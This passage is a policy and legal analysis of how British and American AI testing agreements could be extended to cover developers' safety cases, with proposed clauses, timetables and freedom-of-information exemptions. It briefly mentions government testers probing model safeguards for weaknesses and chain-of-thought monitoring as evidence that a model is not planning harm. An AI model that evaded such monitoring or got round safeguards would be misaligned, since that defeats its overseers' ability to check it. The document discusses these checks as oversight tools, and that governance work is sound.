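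NIST's 2024 announcement emphasized safety and "a range of risk areas", while its 2026 announcement emphasized national security and the state of international competition in AI. If the agreements changed in the same way, a safety case about cyber attacks or biological weapons would fit them easily, but one about a model's influence on its users' opinions might not. However, press releases reflect current politics, and the agreements' clauses may have changed less than the announcements did.

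According to the May 2026 announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, that is about two a month.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that normally refuses to help with a cyber attack may still be able to carry one out, and a tester who sees only refusals would underestimate it. Tests without safeguards are therefore the right evidence for an inability argument, which claims that the system cannot do serious harm, while tests with safeguards on can support the claim that the safeguards work. A developer could use either kind of result in a safety case if CAISI shares it and allows the developer to cite it.

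Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Both arrangements give CAISI expertise that it would struggle to hire, such as knowledge of how foreign states attack computer networks. A developer dealing with CAISI is therefore in effect dealing with other agencies too, and it would want to know this before sending a document that describes the weak points of its safeguards.

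The announcements leave open several points that would decide whether safety cases could be added to these agreements:

- how long before release a developer hands over a model, and whether it can hold a particular model back
- whether any documents come with the model, and whether they include the developer's reasons for thinking it safe
- which agencies may keep copies of confidential material, and for how long
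- whether a developer can edit or block a report on its model
- how either side ends the agreement.

NIST says the agreements were drafted with the flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. This might let CAISI request a new kind of document without renegotiating, but the terms might equally be loose enough for a developer to decline.

In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, the two countries pledge to advance the partnership between the American CAISI and the British AISI, including by improving their understanding of the most advanced models.

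### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump added another voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on AI and cyber security. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could harm American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework around it with developers. The framework was to work roughly like this:

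1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using the classified test and after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

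Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. Because the test is classified, a developer may not know in advance how close its model is to the threshold, although agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order chose the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as NIST. The Commerce Department is to be consulted, through NIST, on the design of the test and the framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about whether a model is covered. NIST, whose testing centre already has agreements with five developers, therefore has no guaranteed part in that decision. Relying on the NSA probably makes sense for judging hacking ability, where it has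 far more experience, but would make less sense for reviewing a whole safety case, most of which may have nothing to do with cyber attacks.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners. Morrison Foerster at one point summarises this as access "for 30 days before deployment", which could be misread as 30 days before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 July and to the public on 1 August, government access could begin on 1 June, which is 30 days before the partners get the model and 61 days before the public does. If the developer releases the model straight to the public, the order has no date to count from. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a developer that offered access for three days would be within the wording.

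In return, the order requires the framework to include "appropriate" protections for what developers share, covering confidentiality, cyber security, the risk of leaks by insiders, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The list is sensible and longer than in any of the British memorandums. But the order leaves the content of each protection to the framework, and under its general provisions it creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked would need a contract or some other law to sue.

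The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control of when they release a model and that the government gets no veto.

This rule limits only what officials can do under that section, and other laws give them further powers. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in mid-June to make Anthropic take two of its models offline. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's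 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a model as a national security risk. If she is right, developers may join the framework partly to avoid harsher measures, and their participation is weaker evidence of what they would volunteer to a government without such powers, such as the British government.

The order concerns access to models and does not mention safety cases. WilmerHale expects developers and agencies to negotiate which materials come with a model, who receives them, and how to handle trade secrets. It also advises companies with existing CAISI agreements to check how the framework affects them. A safety case could become one of these materials, but officials would have to request it.

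The details of the Trump administration's framework for voluntary AI model tests are secret. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capabilities. The White House went over the framework with companies the next day. It did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

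"Finalised" may also be too strong. 高 reports that people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, and that the White House had not put any single department or official in charge. Officials also told the companies that, for now, they would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

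By September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and the industry accord, but there is no sign that it has published the framework since.

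Governments have good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. A published threshold for hacking ability could help a developer train a model to score just below it, and published test questions could help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the other terms, such as how many days of access the government expects, which documents it asks for, or what it promises to do with them. If these terms are secret, a developer that missed the August meeting cannot prepare, another government cannot copy what works, and journalists cannot tell whether a company that says it takes part is meeting its obligations.

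### What developers have shared and what it changed

The best-documented result of these arrangements is the safeguard testing that Anthropic and OpenAI described in September 2025, in which both companies worked with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI to find weaknesses in their systems. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the companies gave its researchers in-depth access to their models, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Later that month, NIST (2025) reported that both companies had made security improvements as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations, conducted with AISI.

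Knowing how the safeguards work helps a tester find weaknesses in them. A tester who sees only a chatbot's replies has to guess why it refused a request. If they know that a separate filter scans each reply for certain content, they can try to disguise that content and see whether the filter still catches it. The developer can then fix any weakness this reveals. The same details would be central to a safety case for a model too capable for its developer to argue that it is unable to cause serious harm.

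Two developers have already trusted governments with some of the most sensitive evidence that a safety case would contain. This suggests that secrecy need not prevent submission, at least for these companies. The work of writing the argument may be a bigger obstacle. Still, a company might let a small group of specialists examine a safeguard but refuse to send a file about it, because officials could copy and forward the file.

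The evidence comes from the participants, who all had reason to present the work as a success. AISI's announcement does not list the weaknesses or the repairs and refers readers to the companies' blog posts. Outsiders can reasonably believe that the testing led to repairs, but they will find it harder to judge how serious the weaknesses were or whether the companies left any unrepaired.

The British memorandums with these two companies do not mention model access, yet AISI got access that it describes as in-depth. Cooperation evidently depended more on working relationships between researchers, and perhaps on confidential contracts, than on the published texts. A vague memorandum therefore does not necessarily mean that little is happening, and adding a clause on safety cases may not be enough to get developers to produce them.

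The documented results of AISI's work with Google DeepMind are research and testing. By December 2025 the two had worked together for two years, and that year they collaborated on monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Their research memorandum expands this work. If such monitoring proves reliable, developers could use it in a safety case as evidence that a capable model is not planning something harmful. AISI's announcement reports no resulting change to a Google model.

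The public knows less about the results of American testing than it did a year ago. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had recently begun answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

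This means the agency a developer signed with may not control what happens to the information the developer hands over. A company might be willing to share a frank account of its model's weaknesses with NIST's engineers but much less willing to share it with political staff, particularly if the same government is deciding whether to restrict the model's release. The published British texts would not prevent a similar change, because they do not limit who in government may see what a developer shares, and they do not commit AISI to publishing anything.

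## Drafting a memorandum that covers safety cases

The published British memorandums do not require safety cases, set dates for them or limit who in government may read them. An official who wants such terms can draft a new memorandum or add a schedule to an existing one. Before writing any clauses, the two sides have to decide how much of the text a court should be able to enforce.

### Choosing the legal form

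| Form | What a court could enforce | Speed | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding memorandum | Nothing, unless the parties make part of it binding | Fairly quick, since neither side risks a lawsuit | Timetable, contents and replies |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Secrecy and limits on use, but not submission | Probably the quickest | Protecting documents |
| US cooperative research and development agreement | Terms of a joint research project, including secrecy | Slower, since the agency must approve each one | Developing test methods together |
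| Contract | Anything it states clearly, including a duty to submit | Probably the slowest | A developer that is willing to be bound |

A non-binding memorandum suits the timetable because nobody yet knows how long a good safety case takes to write or review. Lawyers will accept a deadline more readily if their client cannot be sued for missing it. However, calling a document a memorandum does not make it non-binding. Griffith University's *MOU vs Agreement* (2023) warns staff that memorandums often contain clauses meant to be binding, and Moore Barlow's *Lessons from Sundorne Products v Geminor* warns that a preliminary agreement may be binding whatever the parties intended. The memorandum should therefore state which of its clauses are binding.

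A non-disclosure agreement covers much less than a memorandum, but it covers what developers care about most, which is confidentiality. NIST's *Non-Disclosure Agreement for Receipt of Proprietary Information* is a two-page form with blanks for the company, the information and the NIST employees who will receive it. NIST may use the information only for internal experiments or evaluation. The agreement covers whatever the company discloses within one year of signing, and NIST must protect each item for three years from receipt. If the parties sign on 1 January 2027, a safety case that arrives on 25 May 2027 is protected until 25 May 2030. An update sent in February 2028 is not covered unless they renew the agreement.

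The form also protects only written material that the company has marked as confidential. If a developer explains a weakness in a meeting, it must send a marked summary within 30 days, or the form does not protect what it said. A developer that answers a reviewer's questions by phone could easily miss this requirement. The scope of the three-year limit is also slightly unclear, and a developer should settle it before signing. The limit applies to the paragraphs on standard of care and marked material, but not expressly to the separate promise to keep the information confidential and use it only for evaluation.

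American federal laboratories use cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, for joint projects with companies. According to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a project must fit the agency's mission and raise no conflict of interest. The company can contribute money, but NIST cannot pay the company. NIST may protect proprietary information for up to five years. However, it emphasises publishing research results, which it may hold back for up to a year, or for up to five years only in extraordinary cases. The template from NIST (2018) also limits proprietary information to what was "developed exclusively at private expense", which might exclude parts of a safety case that rest on joint tests with the government. A CRADA is therefore better for working out how to test safeguards than for delivering a safety case. Critics might also doubt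 a reviewer whose laboratory takes money from the developer.

A contract can oblige a developer to submit a safety case, and some companies prefer the certainty of a contract. Ordnance Survey's *Guidance for government customers working with OS* explains that the mapping company generally cannot work under a non-binding memorandum because it needs to know who pays and who owns the intellectual property. Payment matters less for a safety case, since the developer is not selling anything, but ownership still matters. However, a government would struggle to put a figure on its loss from a late safety case, so the contract would have to specify the remedy. Few developers are likely to agree to such a term while their rivals are not bound by it.

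In the United States, the choice also depends on which legal power the agency is using. NIST's *Agreement Authorities*, a table from December 2023, lists non-disclosure agreements and CRADAs as open to companies, but describes memorandums as non-binding agreements with state agencies or public universities. Yet NIST used the term "memorandum of understanding" for its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The table may be incomplete, but an American official should ask the agency's lawyers which power those agreements relied on before copying them.

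### A non-binding memorandum with a binding annex

The most practical arrangement is probably a non-binding memorandum with a binding annex on confidentiality. Mallesons, an Australian law firm, describes a memorandum that states it is not legally binding except on limited matters such as confidentiality. Stony Brook University, however, advises that a non-binding memorandum should not deal with confidentiality at all. Putting the binding terms in a separately signed annex satisfies both.

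The annex needs to do four things:

1. It identifies the confidential information, who may read it and for what purpose.
2. It states that it binds both sides even though the memorandum does not, and that it prevails where the two conflict.
3. It keeps protecting documents already submitted after the memorandum ends.
4. It names the governing law and what the developer can claim if the government breaks its promise.

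Mallesons adds that binding terms must be sufficiently certain and that each side must give something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The second requirement is harder to meet here because the memorandum does not oblige the developer to send anything. The annex could provide that the government's promise takes effect for each document when it arrives, so that the developer gives the document in return for secrecy. In England the parties can also sign the annex as a deed, which needs no consideration.

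If someone leaks information protected by a binding annex, a court can award money but cannot make the information secret again. The annex also cannot override freedom of information law, so its wording has to fit the exemptions in that law.

### Ten clauses to negotiate

All the terms in the right-hand column below are proposals. None comes from an existing agreement.

| Clause | A developer would prefer | A government would prefer | Proposed middle |
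|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Public releases that the developer considers frontier models | Every model, including those only staff use | Every model with a new public name or version number, and any model in wider use among staff |
| Minimum contents | Whatever the developer thinks relevant | Full argument and raw test data | All four parts, the developer's confidence in each main claim, and a list of what it withheld |
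| Due date | Day of release | Three months before release | Draft 30 days before, final version 3 days before |
| Updates | When the developer sees fit | After every change | Within 15 days of a listed trigger |
| Permitted uses | Comments to the developer | Any lawful purpose, including enforcement | Review, research and policy, with narrow exceptions for enforcement |
| Readers | A few named people | Any official with a reason | Named people at AISI, others after five working days' notice, foreign governments only with consent |
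| What the government owes | A statement that the system is safe enough | No fixed duties | Questions and written comments by set dates, but no approval |
| Publication | Nothing without consent | Whatever the public should know | Dates and a short summary, which the developer checks only for secrets |
| Disagreement | The developer decides and the record stays private | No release until both sides agree | The developer decides after a meeting, and the summary mentions any dispute |
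| Withdrawal | Immediate | A year's notice | 90 days' notice |

### What the developer submits

A memorandum can cover models that only the developer's staff use, because the developer can report them in confidence. A public commitment cannot easily do this. The memorandum needs to define "wider use among staff". It could count a model once people outside the team that trained it use it for their work. This definition would miss a model that the training team uses to do research, so a government that worries about AI speeding up AI development should explicitly include that case.

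According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must make an argument about outcomes, so a list of the tests a developer ran is not enough. They also expect the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim and how it produced the evidence. An official can check a draft for these elements on the day it arrives, without judging the quality of the argument, and immediately return it if any are missing.

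Their sketch includes the names of the experts who helped set the capability red lines, and this could cause a problem. Names are personal data, which the parties to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) may not process without a further agreement. The developer could describe the experts' qualifications instead of naming them, or the annex could include the necessary agreement.

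The range for the due date has a recent precedent. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft of the American order on AI and cyber security gave the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. These periods are for testing models. Reading a safety case takes less time, but the reviewer also needs to ask questions and read the answers, so 30 days is not excessive.

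A model can change a good deal after release, so the memorandum should list the events that require an update:

- further training uses more than a tenth of the original computation
- a new test contradicts a claim in the safety case
- someone gets past a safeguard that the argument relies on
- the developer offers the system to a new group of users, or lets people download it
- a year has passed since the last version.

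The 15 days should run from the day the developer learns of the event. If its staff discover on 20 August that users have found a way round a safeguard, the update is due by 4 September. Fifteen days is slow if people are already misusing the system, so it would be sensible to add a short notice within two days for safeguard failures. The full update can then explain whether the argument still holds.

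### What the government may do with it

Enforcement will probably be the hardest clause to agree. A developer that expects its own document to turn up in a prosecution will write down as little as possible, and the government will lose the frank account it wanted. But a promise never to use the document could leave officials holding evidence of serious danger that they may not pass on. A compromise might read:

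> AISI will use the safety case to review the system, improve assessment methods and advise ministers. It will not give the safety case to a regulator for enforcement against the developer unless the developer knowingly included a false statement, AISI believes the system is about to cause serious harm, or the law requires it. A regulator may still use its own powers to obtain the same facts.

The last sentence prevents a developer from submitting an embarrassing fact to put it out of a regulator's reach. DSIT cannot make this promise on behalf of independent regulators, so the clause limits what AISI hands over, not what a regulator does with information from elsewhere. No clause should stop officials from reporting wrongdoing. NIST's non-disclosure form preserves officials' rights to communicate with Congress, report dangers to public safety to an inspector general and rely on whistleblower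 protections.

The clause on readers should name people or posts and let AISI add to the list. NIST's form has each recipient sign to acknowledge the terms, which takes little effort and lets a developer know exactly who has seen its document. Sharing with other governments needs separate terms. Under the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the British and American institutes intend to share information across all their activities, in accordance with national law and contracts. A binding annex could therefore prevent AISI from sharing a safety case with the American institute. If the annex doesn't address this, a developer may find that the American government has read a document it sent only to the British government. Some developers would not mind and could consent in advance.

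The memorandum should set separate publication rules for facts, judgements and secrets. The date of submission can be public once the model is released. AISI could publish a one-page summary of its judgement, after giving the developer ten days to point out trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The developer should not be able to soften the judgement itself, or readers will learn to ignore the summaries. The memorandum should also be public, unlike the American testing framework.

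### Replies, disagreement and withdrawal

AISI should not declare developers' systems safe, even though developers would like the government to do so, because the methods are too weak to support such a declaration and AISI would take some of the blame if a system then caused harm. It can instead promise to acknowledge a submission within one working day, ask its questions on time and send written comments. These promises matter because a developer loses money during a 30-day wait. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that the American order on AI and cyber security sets no deadlines for the government's replies, which makes it hard for developers to plan. Under the proposed memorandum, a developer that receives no questions by the agreed day could release on schedule and say publicly that AISI had not replied.

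A new memorandum should state, as the Google DeepMind memorandum does, that participation will neither help nor harm the company in competitive processes. Officials may also be tempted to offer an advantage in government contracts, but a department that bought from companies in return for safety cases would have a reason to be lenient with them.

AISI may remain unconvinced after reading the answers. In Buhl and colleagues' process, the reviewer and the person who decides on release can be different people, and here they must be, because AISI has no power to stop a launch. The clause could require a named director at AISI and a named executive at the developer to meet within three working days. If they still disagree, each writes a page explaining its organization's position, and both pages go to the developer's board before the release. The board can still overrule AISI, but it will have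 AISI's objections in writing. The procedure also lets the developer contest a finding. WSGR Data Advisor notes that developers have little ability to do this under the American order, partly because the record is classified.

A 90-day notice period for ending the memorandum would match the public commitment proposed earlier. NIST's non-disclosure form lets either side end the agreement immediately. That works for an agreement that only protects documents, because NIST's duties continue for whatever it has already received. It would not work for a submission timetable, because a developer could withdraw on the day a draft was due.

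Pressure to withdraw may also come from a third party. On 25 September 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. By 11 October it had reversed this request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A British memorandum cannot prevent such a request, but it could require the developer to tell AISI within two working days if it receives one, unless the law forbids this, so that ministers can take the matter up before the model is released.

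### A timetable and an early release

Under the proposed timetable, a developer sends AISI a draft 30 days before releasing a model, AISI sends questions 20 days before, and the developer answers them 10 days before and submits the final version 3 days before. The draft can contain gaps where tests are still running, as long as it lists them and gives a date for each. The final version should have no gaps and should mark every change, since three days is enough time to check changes but not to review a new argument.

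On 2 June a rival announces a similar model, and the developer brings its release forward by ten days, to 14 June.

| Step | Original date | Position if nobody changes the date | Repaired date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 25 May | 20 days before release | 25 May |
| Questions | 4 June | 10 days before release | 4 June |
| Answers | 14 June | Day of release | 9 June |
| Final version | 21 June | 7 days after release | 11 June |

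If everyone keeps to the original dates, AISI gets answers to its questions on launch day and the final version a week later. Counting back from the new release date does not work either. The draft would have been due on 15 May, ten days before it arrived, even though the developer met the original deadline. AISI's questions would have been due on 25 May, the day it received the draft.

A clause on changes of date would repair most of this:

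> The developer will give AISI a planned release date with the draft and report any change within one working day. If the developer moves the release earlier, AISI will still have ten days to read the draft and three days to read the final version, and the developer will answer questions and revise the safety case in the time that remains. If the new date leaves AISI less time than this, the developer will delay the release or state publicly that it released the model before the review was complete.

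In the example, the developer now has 7 days to answer and revise instead of the original 17. This seems fair, because the developer chose to move the date. AISI is also left with only two days between the answers and the final version to say that an answer is inadequate. The repair does not excuse the developer from its public commitment. If it promised to submit 30 days before release, it has broken that promise, and the published dates will show it.

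Even with the repaired dates, two of AISI's three days fall on a weekend, because 11 June 2027 is a Friday. The memorandum should specify working days for short periods. The final version would then be due on 9 June, the same day as the answers, so the developer would have to answer sooner or delay the launch by a couple of days.

### Faults that recur

Vague memorandums often lack a trigger, meaning an event that makes a document due. Instead, they usually use words such as "ongoing", "enhanced" and "regular". The two sides may then disagree in good faith about whether an update is due, for example when a model has been out for months and its developer has retrained it twice. Tying every duty to an event that both sides would recognise, such as a new version number or a failed safeguard, solves this problem.

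Memorandums also often fail to name a recipient. The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI mentions AISI as a partner but does not specify who would receive documents under a new information-sharing programme. In May 2026, NIST in the United States described its testing centre as industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI systems, but that centre is not necessarily the right office to receive a safety case. The omission becomes apparent when nobody can give the date the government received a document, perhaps because the developer emailed it to an official it had met at a workshop. A memorandum should name a post, a deputy and a single address, and treat a document as submitted only when the recipient acknowledges it.

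Drafters also forget to require anyone to report a late submission. Officials then learn of a release from the news, and their files contain only the safety cases that arrived, so the scheme looks more successful than it is. The developer should have to warn AISI before it misses a deadline, and AISI should have to write to the developer on the next working day if nothing has arrived. Both duties depend on the memorandum setting a deadline. The White House accord, for example, sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, so their work can never be reported as late.

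## Protecting submitted documents from disclosure by law

A confidentiality annex binds only the parties that sign it. A journalist who requests a safety case under freedom of information law has a statutory right to an answer, which officials cannot waive. A court can order the government or the developer to give the document to someone who is suing, and Parliament and Congress can also demand papers. An official can promise to warn the developer and use every available exemption, but cannot promise that the document will stay secret.

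The promise is still useful because some exemptions depend on whether the company supplied the information in confidence, and a written promise is good evidence that it did.

Developers have several reasons to keep parts of a safety case confidential. A description of how they test or train a model may contain trade secrets. A list of safeguards that failed in testing could help an attacker. An admission that staff knew of a danger before release could help someone later harmed by the model win a lawsuit. Exemptions from disclosure cover trade secrets and security weaknesses fairly well, but they give little protection against the use of admissions in lawsuits.

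### The British exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because AISI is part of DSIT. DSIT first decides whether to release a requested document, normally within 20 working days. It should consult the developer but does not need the developer's consent. A requester who is refused can complain to the information regulator and then appeal to a tribunal.

Section 41 covers information that DSIT obtained in confidence from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that somebody could sue over. For commercial documents, this usually means that the information is not already public, that the department knew it was confidential, and that disclosure would harm the owner. The exemption is absolute, so officials do not weigh the public interest separately. They still have to consider it, however, because a claim for breach of confidence fails if the public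 interest in disclosure is strong enough. Most of an unpublished safety case would qualify, but AISI's own comments would qualify only where they reveal what the developer wrote.

Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, damage someone's commercial interests. Officials must then weigh the public interest in withholding the information against the public interest in releasing it, and they release it if the two are equal. A developer should therefore explain how a rival could use each passage. Test methods and safeguard designs would probably qualify, but a bare statement that the risk is acceptable probably would not.

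Section 24 exempts information when withholding it is required to safeguard national security, again subject to the public interest. A minister can sign a certificate that settles whether the exemption is needed, though a tribunal can review the certificate. The exemption would cover instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, but it would not cover a whole safety case merely because the body that received it has "security" in its name. Section 23 gives absolute protection to information from or about the intelligence agencies, such as a threat briefing that the developer quotes.

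### The American exemptions

The main American exemption, Exemption 4, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person outside government. Since 1974, courts had generally asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in a case about the Argus Leader newspaper's request for data on how much each grocery store took in food stamps, and so made the exemption easier to use. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, information is confidential at least where its owner actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

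The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* is confidential turns this into questions for agencies:

1. Does the company customarily keep the information private? If not, it is not confidential.
2. Did the government expressly or implicitly promise confidentiality when it received the information? If so, it is confidential.
3. If there was no promise, did the government indicate that it would publish the information? If it did not, the information is still confidential. If it did, the information normally loses its protection.

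An unpublished safety case submitted under a written promise of confidentiality passes at the second question. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* says that an agency's history of protecting similar records can amount to an implied promise, but CAISSI has no public history of receiving safety cases, so it should put its promise in writing. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a promise is always necessary. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that a federal court in Washington has since joined other courts in not always requiring one.

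Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the interests protected by Exemption 4 are the submitter's commercial or financial ones. The harm need not be "substantial", as Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of "Competitive Harm"* (2022) explains. A developer should still say what it would lose from disclosure, even though the Supreme Court dropped the old test.

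The agency makes the first decision, usually after asking the company for its views. The requester can then sue, and a judge decides the matter afresh. The lawsuit closest to a request for a safety case concerned the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded after two crashes. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents the FAA relied on when it let the aircraft fly again. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. A unanimous appeals court upheld that decision in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023).

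Several of the court's reasons would apply to safety cases. The head of the FAA had promised transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised the "most open book the world has ever seen", but neither had specifically promised to release these documents. The FAA could also redact its own comments where they would reveal Boeing's information, and withhold tables of contents, which Boeing described as a roadmap to its methods. CAISI could use the same reasoning to withhold nearly all of a safety case and much of its own review.

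Two other American protections are narrower. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security with an express request for protection. The department's programme office decides whether a submission qualifies. Qualifying information is exempt from freedom of information requests, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's consent, provided the company submitted it in good faith. This protection comes closest to addressing developers' fear of lawsuits. But it doesn't cover a safety case sent only to CAISI, which belongs to a different department, and a chapter on biological weapons or manipulation of users has little to do with infrastructure. A developer could separately submit a chapter on attacks against power grids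 to Homeland Security.

The statute on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) bars agencies from disclosing confidential commercial information that a partner supplies during the research. It also lets a laboratory withhold jointly produced results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. The laboratory applies these rules, and a court can review a refusal to disclose. A safety case written for a release decision would be covered only if the agreement made it part of the research.

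### One request, passage by passage

Suppose a journalist asks both DSIT and CAISSI for the safety case of a model released six months ago. The developer submitted the safety case voluntarily, and both bodies promised in writing to keep it confidential. The developer has also published a system card. Officials must review the document part by part, because both countries' freedom of information laws require them to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

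| Passage | DSIT | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and submission date | Release | Release |
| Description copied from the system card | Release | Release |
| Acceptable risk of one in ten million a year | Probably release | Probably release |
| Unpublished test methods and detailed scores | Withhold | Withhold |
| A working method of bypassing a safeguard | Withhold | Withhold |
| Admission that the developer cut testing short to launch on time | Probably release | Uncertain, perhaps withhold |
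| Names of outside experts | Withhold as personal data | Withhold for privacy |
| Reviewer's comments | Release parts that reveal no secrets or protected advice | Release parts that reveal no secrets or protected advice |

The risk threshold is unpublished, so a developer would argue that it is confidential. But a rival gains little from knowing it, and the public has an interest in knowing how much danger a company considers acceptable. In Britain that interest could defeat the claim of confidence. In the United States the developer would struggle to identify any commercial harm, though a judge who gave more weight to the 2019 ruling than to the 2016 amendment might let CAISI withhold the threshold.

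It is harder to say whether the admission about testing would be protected. In Britain, the public interest is probably strong enough to justify release, because the passage bears directly on whether the developer took proper care. An American agency would ask whether disclosure would cause the developer more than embarrassment. The developer might reply that it would lose customers, and courts could reasonably disagree about whether the exemption is meant to prevent that kind of harm.

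The journalist would probably receive a few readable pages and many redactions. How the developer drafts the document affects the number of redactions. If the admission and the details of a safeguard are in the same sentence, officials may withhold both. A developer should put sensitive details in separate annexes and give a reason for protecting each one, which is much more persuasive than stamping "confidential" on every page.

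### When one government shares with another

Even if a developer has settled all this with AISI, its document may still end up abroad. Britain has information-exchange agreements with three countries that have their own AI institutes, but the published accounts of these agreements are brief.

The UK government's summary of its 2024 memorandum with the United States has the widest wording, but makes sharing subject to contracts. Under the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, announced on 25 May 2026, the institutes will share information on frontier AI capabilities and research findings. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, published on 13 October 2026, promises enhanced information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are intelligence partners: Britain, the United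 States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. None of these accounts mentions safety cases or requires a developer's consent. The Australian and Canadian announcements do not mention contracts either, although AISI would still owe the developer any duty of confidence it had accepted.

Consent matters because a copy held abroad is subject to the law there. A journalist in Ottawa could request it under Canadian law, and a committee of Congress could demand it from CAISI. Exemptions in those countries might well protect it, but the developer would have to argue for confidentiality again, with officials who had made it no promises. The recipient may also have powers that AISI lacks, such as the export controls that the US Commerce Department used against Anthropic, which may make a developer less frank.

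A consent clause could name the foreign institute, the version of the document and the purpose, and forbid the institute from passing the document on. It should also require written assurances before anything leaves AISI. For example, before the US Federal Aviation Administration gives protected information to another US agency, that agency must explain in writing why it needs the information and promise to protect it and limit who reads it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*. AISI could often avoid sending the safety case by sharing its general findings about a type of risk instead.

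### The aviation precedent

American aviation shows what a government can do when ordinary exemptions seem too uncertain. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots, mechanics and other staff report safety problems that their employer and the FAA might otherwise never hear about. The airline and the FAA sign a memorandum, along with the employees' union if there is one. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) gives the template and describes the process:

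1. An employee reports an event to the programme.
2. A committee with one representative from each party reads the report and tries to reach consensus on whether to accept it.
3. If the committee cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides.
4. If they accept the report, the committee can recommend corrective action, such as retraining. The FAA takes no enforcement action against the employee who completes it.

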